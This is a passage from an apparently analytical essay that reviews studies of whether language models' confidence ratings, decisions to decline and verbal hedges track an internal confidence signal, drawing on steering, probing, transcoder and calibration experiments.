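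GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. Given the option, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its confidence in the first phase helped to predict which questions it would decline in the second:

log [P(decline) ÷ (1 − P(decline))] = a − 4.87 × confidence

The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%, although the prompt had not mentioned this threshold. On the curve relating confidence to declining, the model declines roughly 73% of the time at 57% confidence and 27% of the time at 97%. Confidence had about ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, how easily a search found relevant text on Wikipedia, or any measured feature of wording. But confidence alone predicted the model's choices only loosely, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 means no help and 1 means perfect prediction.

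Steering had a much larger effect. Gemma declined 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% under the strongest low-confidence push and 53.7% under the strongest high-confidence push. Pushing the model towards high confidence made it answer more often, as misplaced confidence would.

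That result is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The researchers built the steering direction by comparing questions where the best answer was far more probable than declining with questions where it was only slightly more probable, so the direction may partly be one for declining. They attribute 67% of the effect to confidence moving from the option to decline to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But Gemma picks the most probable option, so what they measure as a shift in confidence is very nearly the decision itself.

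In the last phase, GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but it didn't apply the threshold literally. The threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or decline was approximately:

threshold (%) = 1.80 × confidence (%) − 97.6

A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to declining when the threshold equalled its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o switched from mostly answering to mostly declining at a threshold of 46%. So if the prompt told it to answer whenever it was more than 60% confident, it would usually decline even when it was 80% confident. Gemma barely responded to the original instruction, and the researchers tried 20 rewordings and chose the one that made it decline most reliably. Both models' decisions depended on their confidence and on the threshold in the instruction, but neither model simply compared the two.

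The ratings from the first phase are better evidence of a state that guides behaviour. They correlated only weakly with the rescaled probabilities, at about 0.3 to 0.4, but each measure improved predictions of which questions a model would decline in all four models the researchers analysed. The ratings came from a separate exchange in which the model couldn't decline. The best explanation is that the network computes something about its answer that affects both the rating and the later decision to answer or decline.

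The two studies locate the signal in different places. Steering at the token just before the answer had no effect on the rating in the trivia experiments, but steering at the corresponding token changed the decisions in the multiple-choice experiments. A likely reason is that a multiple-choice prompt has already listed the possible answers by then, so the network can assess them before choosing. In the trivia task, there is nothing to assess until the model has written an answer. A network computes confidence in this sense when it has answers to assess, which needn't be at the same position in every task.

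### One number behind sixteen responses

Most of these experiments did not let the model write out its reasoning before answering. Smolin and Wilder had their models reason first, and tested only whether one number, the degree of belief z, could account for all 16 of a model's responses to a case.

They tested z on cases they had not used for fitting. For each new case, they estimated z from the model's three stated probabilities and used it to predict the model's 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, these predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the responses.

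With a flexible enough formula, a single number could predict all 16 responses, because its digits could encode them. Smolin and Wilder ruled this out by allowing only formulas in which a higher z makes the model more likely to act. Adding a second number or using more complicated curves hardly improved the predictions. This fits the idea of a single degree of belief, although the lead study on declining found that ratings and token probabilities each carried separate information. The written reasoning may explain the difference, because it lets a model combine several considerations before it responds.

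In the hardest test, Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula to two of the three areas and two of the three ways of wording a decision, then predicted the rest. For example, they might use votes in Werewolf and forecasts of experiments to learn how a model turns belief into action, then predict whether it would accept a bet that a patient had kidney disease. For the strongest models, z still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation.

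Weaker models did much worse. The decisions of Gemma 3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, became more likely as z rose, but the relationship was loose, and the probabilities that weak models stated were poor predictors of their decisions. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it may not be productive to view early language models as having beliefs, but that the description works well for highly capable ones. Premise 3 is about language models in general, so it may be true of only some of them.

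### The imitation objection

As Lin and colleagues warned, a model might only be imitating someone whose ratings are well calibrated. For a similar reason, Keeling and Street do not use models' reports about themselves as evidence.

The objection is strong against a single rating. But a model that successfully imitates a well-calibrated person on questions new to both is itself well calibrated. To do this, it has to give higher ratings to better answers, so something in the network has to register which answers are better.

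Herrmann and Levinstein make a similar reply to critics who say that a model can't know anything because it only predicts the next word. The critics describe what the network is trained to do, which leaves open how it does it. Evolution favours organisms that leave descendants, yet it produced people who can often tell truth from falsehood, because that ability helped them reproduce. Keeping track of what is true might likewise help a network predict text.

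In the patching experiment, the model's confidence ratings depended on the answer as well as the topic. When Kumaran and colleagues wiped out the content of the answers but left the questions in place, ratings that had been high fell to the lowest class. This is evidence against the objection that the network might only have learned which topics people usually sound sure about, and so give high ratings to any answer about, say, capital cities.

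The study of models declining to answer tried to rule out the same explanation by measuring ten features of each question's wording, but these accounted for only 23% of the variation in its numerical summaries of the questions. The study could therefore have missed a subtler habit tied to certain kinds of question.

The reply therefore shows that good imitation probably requires a state that works like confidence, but a model's ratings may still not report that state accurately, as Lin and colleagues worried. A network could have an internal state marking an answer as doubtful and still print "95%" if it had been trained to sound sure.

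### Whether a useful number is a belief

Smolin and Wilder's z is a number in the researchers' formula, and predicting a system with a number doesn't give the system a belief. A kidney-risk calculator would pass a version of their test, because it could state a probability and recommend screening above some threshold, and an observer could predict one from the other. DeVita argues more generally in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism credits artificial systems with too many mental states. The blogger Congdon (2025) raises the same problem for Chalmers's quasi-states in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned its users' statements back into questions, would seem to "quasi-desire" to know more about them. Congdon thinks that the difference between ELIZA and a modern model is more than one of degree, and that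 philosophers will eventually have to say which systems have real mental states.

Smolin and Wilder's test is more demanding than these examples suggest. ELIZA would fail it, since its replies would bear no steady relation to a patient's risk. The calculator would pass in the area of kidney disease but couldn't produce answers in the other two areas, let alone follow a pattern learned there. An interpretationist can say that talk of belief is useful because the pattern is so broad. Lederman and Mahowald accept that one can explain a model's behaviour in other terms, but point out that attributing beliefs and desires to it makes prediction much more efficient. For example, it's easier to predict whether a model will take a bet from how likely it rates the event than by tracing billions of multiplications.

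That reply won't satisfy a mentalist, and Smolin and Wilder themselves add that a network might produce the same pattern in a quite different way from a brain.

One objection to studies of models' internal states is that a network may contain information without using it. Keeling and Street add that a probe that predicts which statements are true might be detecting something other than belief. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements, a probe that detected those desires would work just as well.

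A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, so probes alone can't show that a model has a state that works like confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found a clear case of this. A probe could read confidence from the token after the line break, but steering at that token had no effect on the model's confidence ratings. Steering at the line break itself changed the ratings in the expected direction, which wouldn't happen if the network ignored the activations there.

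By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, the evidence for Gemma is strongest on use. It is moderate on accuracy, since a right answer is rated above a wrong one 71% of the time (chance is 50%). Some evidence supports uniformity, because the line break mattered for mathematics and exam questions as well as trivia. The evidence is weakest on coherence. Kumaran and colleagues did not examine whether high confidence in one answer goes with low confidence in its rivals, and in the Qwen model that Matta and colleagues tested, the ratings of incompatible answers were often all close to certainty.

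In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein say that a mind requires both internal representations and dispositions to act, and they judge the evidence for the dispositions inconclusive. The experiments on declining and betting add to that evidence, but a model that declines a quiz question, or recommends a bet it won't have to pay for, is acting only in a limited sense.

Premise 3 is probably false of the models in these studies on a functionalist reading, and it is false of the strongest of them on an interpretationist reading. Whether any of them has a credence in the full sense that Keeling and Street describe is still open. The signal at the line break is more like an assessment of an answer ("1912 is a good reply here") than a degree of belief about New Mexico, although the two may often coincide.

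### Model, character or conversation

If there is a belief, it isn't obvious what holds it. The same fixed set of parameters may be used in thousands of conversations at once, some of which may reach opposite conclusions about the same patient. The network can also play characters, so a user who asks for a boastful quizmaster may get very different confidence ratings from one who asks for a cautious librarian. Chalmers thinks users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, the entity that is unsure about New Mexico exists only as long as that conversation does.

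Critics can argue from this that if nobody can say whose belief it is, there may be no belief. But the question is partly factual, and Smolin and Wilder show how measurements can address it. In the second part of their experiment with repeated reasoning, they collected all 16 responses, not just probabilities, after each of 20 pieces of reasoning about a case. They then predicted some of the responses from others given after either the same piece of reasoning or a different one about the same case.

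Predictions were usually better within the same piece of reasoning, sometimes by a wide margin. But responses from a different run usually still had some predictive value, which suggests that part of the belief comes from the parameters the runs share. How much comes from the parameters and how much from the conversation will vary with the question. A model that has read "New Mexico became a state in 1912" thousands of times in training will presumably give that date in every conversation. Its suspicion of a player in Werewolf, however, depends on the transcript and on how its reasoning goes in that run.

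The internal experiments fit this division. Training determines the mechanism that computes confidence at the line break, but the signal it produces is specific to one answer in one text. "The model was unsure" therefore often describes a single run, and a researcher who means the network should show that the result holds across many runs.

None of the three studies tested the role of character. One could ask Gemma to play the boastful quizmaster and see whether the signal at the line break rises along with the ratings. If only the ratings rose, the confidence would seem to belong to something beneath the character, and the character would be overstating it. If both rose, there would be more reason to attribute the confidence to the character.

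### Confidence without a feeling of doubt

The word "doubt" can also refer to a feeling, such as the unease of a student who hands in an answer she suspects is wrong. But people can have degrees of confidence without any such feeling. Someone may think a parcel is 70% likely to arrive today, and stay home for it, without feeling anything in particular about the chance that it won't. Feeling and confidence can also conflict, as when a traveller is sure she locked the door but still feels uneasy about it.

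Keeling and Street note that one can consistently hold that a computer could have credences but not experiences, because a theory that treats beliefs as computational states need not treat feelings the same way. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It argues that the everyday practice of attributing mental states gives some grounds, open to later correction, for crediting models with beliefs and knowledge, as long as those words imply little about what a mind is. It calls for more caution about conscious experience.

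The experiments can't settle whether models feel anything. Steering changes ratings and decisions, and Smolin and Wilder's z predicts them, but we would see the same results whether or not the models felt anything. If "uncertainty" in premise 3 means felt doubt, these studies give no reason to accept or reject the premise.

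## Whether hedges follow the model's own confidence

In their fourth premise, the critics grant that a model may have something like confidence, but deny that it helps produce the model's hedges. The experiments on Gemma don't refute this claim, because they traced the effect of a confidence signal on ratings and on decisions to decline, not on hedges. A model has to give a rating when asked, usually after its answer, but it usually hedges without being asked, and often before the answer.

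### Ratings and hedges on the same questions

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, compared models' numerical confidence ratings with their hedges on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. In three separate conditions, they asked models for a numerical rating, told them to hedge when uncertain, or just asked the question. They trained a small program on people's judgments of such sentences and used it to turn each answer's wording into a confidence score. The table shows how often a right answer came with more confidence than a wrong one for three models from 2025, where chance is 50%.

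| Model | Numerical rating | Hedges, with the instruction | Hedges, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72% | 53% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 84% | 80% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 82% | 62% |

GPT-5 seems able to tell its good answers from its bad ones when judged by its ratings but not by its hedges, while the opposite holds for Claude Sonnet 4. Refusals may explain some of this difference, because Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence, which rewards a model for declining questions it would have got wrong. Still, a model can give good ratings without hedging well, and vice versa.

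### "Might", "I don't know" and a score out of five

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, compared three ways of conveying uncertainty and then altered the network to see what produced them. They used 450 short stories about, for example, a pencil in a red, white or blue box. If the story rules out red and white, the pencil is in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil might be in the blue box. 150 of the stories settled the question and 300 left it open.

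Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, had to do one of three tasks: complete a sentence such as "The pencil …", answer the question or say "I don't know", or score its confidence from 1 to 5, where anything below 5 counted as uncertain. It consistently conveyed certainty when the story settled the question. When the story left the question open, the model wrongly conveyed certainty in 14% of completed sentences, 27% of responses when it could say "I don't know", and 80% of confidence scores.

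The scores may look worse than they should, partly because the model had to give them without first writing an answer. In Kumaran and colleagues' trivia experiments, the signal behind the ratings appeared only once there was an answer to assess. A score of 5 is also ambiguous, since a reader can be completely certain that the story doesn't say where the pencil is.

*Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) used stories to test whether models produce epistemic expressions that fit the evidence. The models' performance was limited and not robust, and Li and colleagues recommend improving models' knowledge of what these expressions mean. If a lack of that knowledge is the problem, a model could represent a question as open and still produce the wrong word for it. But when asked what hedging phrases meant, the models in *Rethinking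 Prospect Theory for LLMs* put them in roughly the same order as people do, so the difficulty may lie in choosing a phrase for a situation.

To find out what produced the hedges, Mazzaccara and colleagues used a transcoder, a companion network that breaks a layer's computation into many parts called features. They looked for features that were more active when the story left the question open and that made "might" or "could" more likely as the next word and "is" or "did" less likely. Then they boosted or suppressed the top 20 features while the model wrote.

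| Response | Stories that left the question open | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 34 that the model had answered with certainty | Boosted 2.5 times | 32 answers became hedged |
| Hedge | Those it had correctly hedged | Suppressed | Correct hedging fell from 99% to 0% |
| "I don't know" | 82 that it had answered with certainty | Boosted 3 times | 30 answers became "I don't know" |
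| Score | 241 that it had scored 5 | Boosted 3 times | 1 score fell below 5 |

Altering random features had no such effect. Suppressing the 20 features most closely tied to certainty didn't make the model hedge in settled stories. Mazzaccara and colleagues infer that this model makes flat statements by default, and that a small group of features overrides this default when the story calls for a hedge.

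The effect on "might" is partly due to the researchers picking features that push towards that word. But they also picked features that respond to whether the story leaves the question open, and the same features produced "I don't know", which doesn't contain "might". So in this model, features that respond to an open question help produce the hedge. That counts against premise 4, at least if responding to an open question is a kind of uncertainty.

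A hedge may not express the model's own uncertainty. "It might be in the blue box" is the correct answer to the story, and a model could give it with full confidence. The story leaves the answer open, so its reader isn't missing a fact that others have, as someone unsure when New Mexico became a state would be. The features may have as much to do with possibility as with confidence. When the researchers boosted them on questions about what people could do, "someone can start a fire" became "someone could start a fire". The study covers only one small model, which wrote no reasoning before its answers.

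The features barely affected the scores. The model already gave the score of 5 an average probability of 95% in the cases it got wrong, which left little room for change. Still, the result suggests that hedges and scores depend on partly different things in this model.

### Two averages for a hedge

For ordinary factual questions, most researchers look for a statistical link between hedges and some other measure. Two studies do so by giving each hedge a number of its own. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, by Liu, Zong and colleagues, uses marker confidence, the share of correct answers among those that contain the hedge:

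marker confidence = correct answers with the hedge ÷ all answers with the hedge

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, by Liu and Cohan, uses marker internal confidence, the mean sampling consistency of the sentences that contain the hedge:

marker internal confidence = total consistency of sentences with the hedge ÷ number of those sentences

Suppose a model writes "probably" in four one-sentence answers:

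| Answer | Correct? | Sampling consistency |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.9 |
| B | Yes | 0.8 |
| C | No | 0.9 |
| D | Yes | 0.6 |

The marker confidence of "probably" is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, and its marker internal confidence is 3.2 ÷ 4 = 0.80. If all four answers had been wrong, the marker confidence would be 0, but the marker internal confidence would still be 0.80. A user deciding whether to trust an answer needs the marker confidence. Premise 4 is about the model's own confidence, whether or not its answers are correct, so the marker internal confidence is closer to what we need to test it.

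Both averages let a model use words in its own way. A model might write "perhaps" only in answers it gives nearly every time it is asked the question. People would misread the word at first, but it would still be informative if the model used it consistently.

### How often hedged answers are right

Liu, Zong and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on seven datasets covering subjects such as common sense, mathematics, medicine and law. They calculated each hedge's marker confidence from one set of questions and used it to predict accuracy on new questions. On average, the predictions were off by about 8 percentage points when the new questions came from the same dataset and 18 when they came from a different one. When the models stated their confidence as a number instead, the average error was 17 points. Hedges therefore usually predicted accuracy better than numbers did within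 the same dataset, though GPT-4o's numbers were slightly better even there.

The order of the hedges was only weakly consistent across datasets. On a scale where 1 means the same order in every dataset and 0 means no relation, the average was 0.21 and the best model scored 0.37. The hedges' values were also close together within each dataset.

Some of the instability comes from differences in the model's accuracy across datasets, not from how it hedges. A model might answer 90% of common-sense questions and 50% of legal ones correctly, and add "probably" to a random tenth of its answers in both. The marker confidence of "probably" would then be about 0.90 for common sense and 0.50 for law, although the model uses the word the same way in both. Liu, Zong and colleagues found that marker confidence tends to rise and fall with a model's accuracy on the whole dataset, with an average correlation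 of 0.76.

They also count it as a failure that only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a hedge that came with a correct answer less than 10% of the time. That test is too strict for yes-or-no datasets, where even guesses are right about half the time.

### How consistent hedged answers are

Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. For each sentence, they sampled 20 more answers to the same question and had another model judge whether each answer contradicted the sentence. They treated "no hedge" as its own category and left out hedges that a model used fewer than ten times.

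A hedge's average consistency predicted the consistency of new sentences from the same task fairly well, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. When the new sentences came from a different task, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. For example, the error is 0.2 if "likely" has an average consistency of 0.80 in one task and a new sentence with "likely" in another task has a consistency of 0.60.

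The order of the hedges carried over mostly because of the difference between hedging and not hedging, rather than the choice of hedge. With unhedged sentences included, most models scored 0.68 or higher on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, scores fell for 11 of the 13 models and rose for the other two. Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27, and Gemini 3 Flash from 0.76 to 0.03. Hedged sentences could also be more consistent than unhedged ones. On science questions, GPT-5's sentences with "most likely" had an average consistency of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for its unhedged sentences.

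The hedges' values also lay close together. Liu and Cohan divided the values' standard deviation within each dataset by their mean, and the models' average ratios ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. If the mean is 0.80, a ratio of 0.08 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.06.

The detailed figures for Qwen3-32B are more encouraging than its score of 0.27 suggests. These are the averages for three hedges in three of the datasets:

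| Hedge | Obscure facts (PopQA) | Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | Science questions (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| "Might" | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| "Possibly" | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

"Possibly" in a science answer goes with higher consistency than "probably" in an answer about an obscure fact, so the word means little to a reader who doesn't know what kind of question the model was answering. But "possibly" had lower average consistency than "probably" in all 11 datasets, as an English speaker would expect. The low overall score may come largely from near-synonyms such as "probably", "likely" and "presumably". Their averages often differ by only a few hundredths, so their order easily changes.

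The prompt in this study probably made the hedges less informative. It instructed models to convey their uncertainty and to "provide only your hedged answer", so even a model that was sure of its answer had to hedge to follow the prompt. Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "reasonably certain" that the diaphragm is the main muscle that inflates the lungs, although the sentence had a consistency of 0.95. When Liu and Cohan used the prompt that assures a model of its self-awareness, the averages for different hedges moved even closer together in all four models they tried.

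Consistency is also only a proxy for confidence, since a model that always gives its best guess is perfectly consistent however confident it is. If it wrote "Probably 1912" in all 20 samples, the hedge would look unnecessary even if it matched the model's confidence exactly. Hedged sentences are also harder to contradict than unhedged ones. Qwen3-32B's sentence "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia" had a consistency of 1.00, but a sampled answer that named another town would not strictly contradict it.

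### Matching each hedge to each answer

The idea of faithful calibration comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They required the wording of each answer, as people would understand it, to match the model's confidence in that answer:

faithfulness = 1 − the average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims in the answer

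Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone. Confidence is the share of 20 sampled answers that don't contradict the claim. Suppose a model's confidence in 1912 is 0.70 and readers take "probably" to mean 70%. "It was probably 1912" then scores 1, while "It was 1912" has a decisiveness of 1 and scores 0.70. If the model's confidence were 1, the unhedged answer would score 1 and the hedged one 0.70, so the measure penalises unnecessary hedges as well as missing ones.

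A model that is nearly always confident could get a high average score without ever hedging. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues sorted answers into ten bands by confidence and gave each band equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, and so does one that hedges at random.

One study tested five Gemini and GPT models on two sets of factual questions and scored how well the decisiveness of their answers matched their confidence. With a plain prompt, no model hedged, and scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. With an instruction to hedge when uncertain, the best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA. The same model scored 0.59 on the other dataset, and only 0.53 on PopQA when the prompt also included examples of good hedging. Even in two of the best-scoring setups, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly related, because models hedged answers they gave consistently and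 stated inconsistent ones without hedging.

The scores for plain prompts have no bearing on premise 4. A model that never hedges may still be very uncertain, but its output contains no hedges whose cause we could examine. Only the hedges produced in response to the instruction can count as evidence, and they give the premise some support.

These models are now old, and later results are more mixed. Tao and colleagues found that telling several newer models to hedge made their wording a much better guide to whether their answers were correct, and that GPT-5 hedged better when it reasoned first. This is evidence that the hedges are useful, but not direct evidence that they are faithful, because a hedge can match the facts without matching the model's confidence.

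Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), two of whom worked on the 2024 test, argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that faithful hedging should be a main goal. The alternative is to withhold doubtful answers, which loses many correct ones. In their simulation of a model with an error rate of 25%, reducing the rate to 5% this way meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. A model that hedged could keep those answers and mark them as doubtful. They think this is achievable because the model would only have to convey its own confidence, not determine whether it was right.

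They still describe current models as poor at this, though they see promise in better prompts, further training and methods that use the network's internal activations. In their 2026 paper, a faithful "I am uncertain" suggests that the model would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. Anyone can test that prediction by repeating the question, and it can hold even if the model has no credence.

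### Training models to convey confidence

Training can make a model's wording match the spread of its answers more closely. Tao and colleagues sampled ten answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 200 questions and assigned each question one of five confidence levels based on how much the answers varied in meaning. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 pairs of questions and sentences, using sentences that other models had written to express the assigned level of confidence. They tested it on new questions without asking it to hedge. On NQ-Open, a dataset they hadn't trained on, a right answer sounded more confident than a wrong one 73% of the time, compared with 50% before training. On new SimpleQA questions, the figure rose only from 48% to 58%, and the answers still sounded far more confident than their accuracy justified.

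The hedges had to generalise from 200 questions to thousands of others, so the trained network must have been responding to something detectable in new questions. This might be a signal of how much its answers would vary, or something simpler, such as how obscure the names in the question are. The test compared hedges with correctness, so its results fit either explanation.

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried something similar with confidence ratings instead of hedges. Before training, the small model Gemma 3 4B gave nearly every answer a rating close to the maximum, and it rated a right answer above a wrong one only 55% of the time. A probe that read the network's activations ranked the right answer higher 81% of the time, so the activations contained much more information about whether answers were right than the ratings conveyed.

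Cacioli's preregistered training used only questions where the model's most common answer was correct. Nearly all of the target ratings were therefore high, and the model's ratings became even less informative. He then trained on all 2,000 questions, and the figure rose to 77%. It stayed at chance when he shuffled the target ratings among the questions. But the trained model almost always gave ratings of 5% or 95%, and it answered fewer questions correctly than before.

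This second result comes from one small model, and Cacioli calls it exploratory. Despite the paper's title, the training targets didn't measure consistency alone. They depended on how many of ten sampled answers were correct according to an answer key, so a model that gave the same wrong answer ten times was trained to give that answer 5% confidence. The training therefore taught the model which questions it tends to get wrong.

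### What poor tracking proves

Hedges that match a model's confidence badly are an unreliable signal, but they don't show that the model has no confidence to convey. Gemma 3 4B's activations were informative even though its ratings were almost useless, and the same could be true of a model's hedges. The model may have been trained to sound sure, or may have learned its hedges from people who were being polite.

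Poor tracking doesn't rule out a causal link either. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has high confidence in 100 answers and low confidence in another 100. It hedges 50% of the high-confidence answers, and low confidence raises this rate to 60%. Of the 110 hedged answers, 60 have low confidence, so a reader who sees a hedge can be only about 55% sure that confidence was low, compared with 50% before seeing it. But low confidence did help to produce hedges, since there would have been about ten fewer without it.

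Premise 4 is false in this example, but the critics are partly right. The model would have hedged about 50 of the 60 low-confidence answers regardless of its confidence, and nobody could tell from the text which ten hedges depended on it. The model's uncertainty does affect how often it writes "perhaps", but someone who says that a particular "perhaps" expresses that uncertainty would usually be wrong.

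People's hedges are unreliable too. An employee may hedge only to be polite to her manager, for example, but nobody concludes from this that people never hedge out of doubt. We have reasons besides reliability to think that doubt sometimes causes human hedges, such as what people say when asked why they hedged. So hedges can be unreliable and still sometimes express uncertainty, but this doesn't show that models' hedges ever do. These studies also can't show whether models' hedges are less reliable than people's, because none of them scored people's own hedges by the same methods.

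Even if hedges closely tracked a model's confidence, that wouldn't prove that the confidence caused the hedging. People may hedge more when they write about obscure subjects, and models may give less consistent answers about those subjects. A model that had copied this habit would hedge more where its answers varied more, even if its confidence had no effect on its wording. To rule this out, researchers have to change the model's confidence while keeping the subject the same, as Kumaran and colleagues did for ratings.

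The signal that Kumaran and colleagues found came after the answer, so it could affect the "I think" in "It was 1912, I think" but not the "Perhaps" in "Perhaps it was 1912". If confidence helps to produce that "Perhaps", the network must have computed it earlier, possibly from the question or during written reasoning. Researchers could look for an earlier signal, raise or lower it while keeping the question the same, and count how often the model begins with "Perhaps".

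## Describing hedges by their statistical role

Critics who reject the sentence "the model was unsure, so it hedged" can instead describe the hedge statistically, by reporting how often it occurs, in what contexts, after what training, and how accurate the hedged claims are. This description doesn't mention belief, so people who disagree about whether machines have minds can agree on the figures.

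### One sentence rewritten three ways

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model answers 1,000 questions about dates and gets 800 right. It hedges 250 of its answers, and 150 of those are right. Of the 750 unhedged answers, 650 are right. The sentence about New Mexico then has three possible replacements:

| Level | Replacement for "the model was unsure, so it hedged" | What we can predict from it | What it leaves out |
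|---|---|---|---|
| Context | "The model hedges 40% of its answers to the New Mexico question, and 2% of its answers about when the Second World War ended." | How often a hedge will appear if someone asks again | Why the rates differ, and whether the answers are right |
| Training | "The rate for New Mexico was 60% until training on human preferences lowered it to 40%." | What is likely to happen to hedging if developers repeat or reverse that training | What the network computes when it writes a particular hedge |
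| Accuracy | "60% of the model's hedged answers about dates are right, and 87% of its unhedged ones." | How often its hedged answers to similar questions will be right | What caused the hedge, and whether this date is right |

At the level of context, the quantity is P(hedge | context), the probability of a hedge given everything the model has in front of it. At the level of training, it is the change in that probability from one version of the model to the next. At the level of accuracy, it is P(correct | hedge), which depends on how the hedges are divided between right and wrong answers:

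P(correct | hedge) = P(hedge | correct) × P(correct) ÷ P(hedge) = 0.1875 × 0.80 ÷ 0.25 = 0.60

Suppose further training removes half the hedges at random and leaves the answers unchanged. Of the remaining 125 hedged answers, 75 are right, so their accuracy is still 60%. But there are now 875 unhedged answers, and their accuracy has fallen from 87% to 83%. A developer who checked only the hedged answers would miss this drop.

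*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 284 multiple-choice questions, using 49 different prompts. Answers with a booster were right 53% of the time and answers with a hedge 32%; guessing would have scored 25%. The markers were therefore informative, although nearly half the answers that sounded certain were wrong. The models date from 2023, and newer ones would get many more of these questions right.

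None of the three replacements keeps the word "so", which in the original sentence means that something about this particular answer made the hedge appear. The replacement about training does give a cause, but only for a general habit of hedging.

### Hedges in human text

Models learn to write from human text, so a statistical account of their hedges has to start with how people hedge. Ulmer and colleagues counted hedges, boosters and percentages in 10,000 news articles, 50,000 Reddit comments, 1,000 scientific preprints and 500 older books. The most frequent expressions differed between these sources. The number 100 was very common in the news, where quoted speakers often say they are completely certain, while 50 was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in preprints.

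The researchers then checked whether the markers that are frequent in these texts are also frequent in what models write. They put 100 questions from each of several exam subjects to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and compared the rankings with a measure called Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of markers in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The values ranged from 0.33 to 0.53. If there are no ties, that means 67% to 77% of pairs were in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. We would expect this if models copy human habits, but it is weak evidence that they do. Ulmer and colleagues don't know whether the models trained on these texts, and their list of markers includes words such as "will" and "should", which are common in almost any English text.

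They also searched four public collections of the sample answers that developers use for instruction tuning, and found more boosters than hedges in three. In most of the collections, though, more than half the markers were neutral or ambiguous, so the imbalance may matter less than it seems.

An earlier study tried to trace a specific behaviour to frequencies like these. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues added 50 phrases, one at a time, to prompts that asked factual questions. Averaged over four sets of questions, GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after a hedge and 40% after a booster. It did worst after verbs that presuppose the truth of what follows. With "We realize it's", it named only 14% of capital cities correctly, although with many other phrases it got them all. On one set of trivia questions, the researchers also tried newer models:

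| Model | Right after boosters | Right after hedges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-3 after further training (text-davinci-003) | 59% | 64% |
| GPT-4 | 79% | 82% |

One might have expected the opposite, since people who say they are certain are presumably right more often than people who say they aren't. Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training text, and counted phrases in posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. These are some of their counts per million words:

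| Phrase | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I think" | 162 | 303 |
| "It should be" | 34 | 68 |
| "It might be" | 10 | 34 |
| **All hedges counted** | **222** | **436** |
| "I know" | 245 | 69 |
| "I'm sure" or "I am sure" | 25 | 20 |
| "It must be" | 8 | 14 |
| **All boosters counted** | **280** | **104** |

People use more boosters when asking for help and more hedges when giving it. "I'm sure" often comes from someone admitting ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", while "I think" is often a polite way to correct a stranger. A model may therefore process a prompt ending in "I'm certain it's" as part of a question, which is less likely to be followed by a correct answer.

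The explanation fits the hedges better than the boosters. "I know" accounts for nearly all the difference in booster use between questions and answers. The other boosters total about 34 per million words in both. But the experiment's 50 phrases included "We know it's" and not "I know". The researchers offered the explanation only as a possibility and did not test it by retraining a model on altered text.

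Accuracy was usually highest when the prompt expressed 70% to 90% certainty, and it fell when the prompt expressed 100% certainty. In a sample of 100 posts containing "100%", 44 used it with a negation, and half of those expressed doubt, as in "I'm not 100% sure". Only three claimed complete certainty. A model trained on such text would be unlikely to associate "100%" with correct answers.

These results come from older models. The gap between hedges and boosters had already shrunk to 3 percentage points in GPT-4, though the researchers ran that model at a different temperature. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), a study of how models alter the certainty of text they rewrite, cites two 2025 papers in which epistemic markers swayed models' judgments of accuracy and misinformation. More recent models can therefore still be sensitive to these phrases, but judging someone else's claim is a different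 task from answering a question. We don't yet know whether "I'm certain it's" still makes the best current models answer worse.

### The same questions from a boss, a monarch and a child

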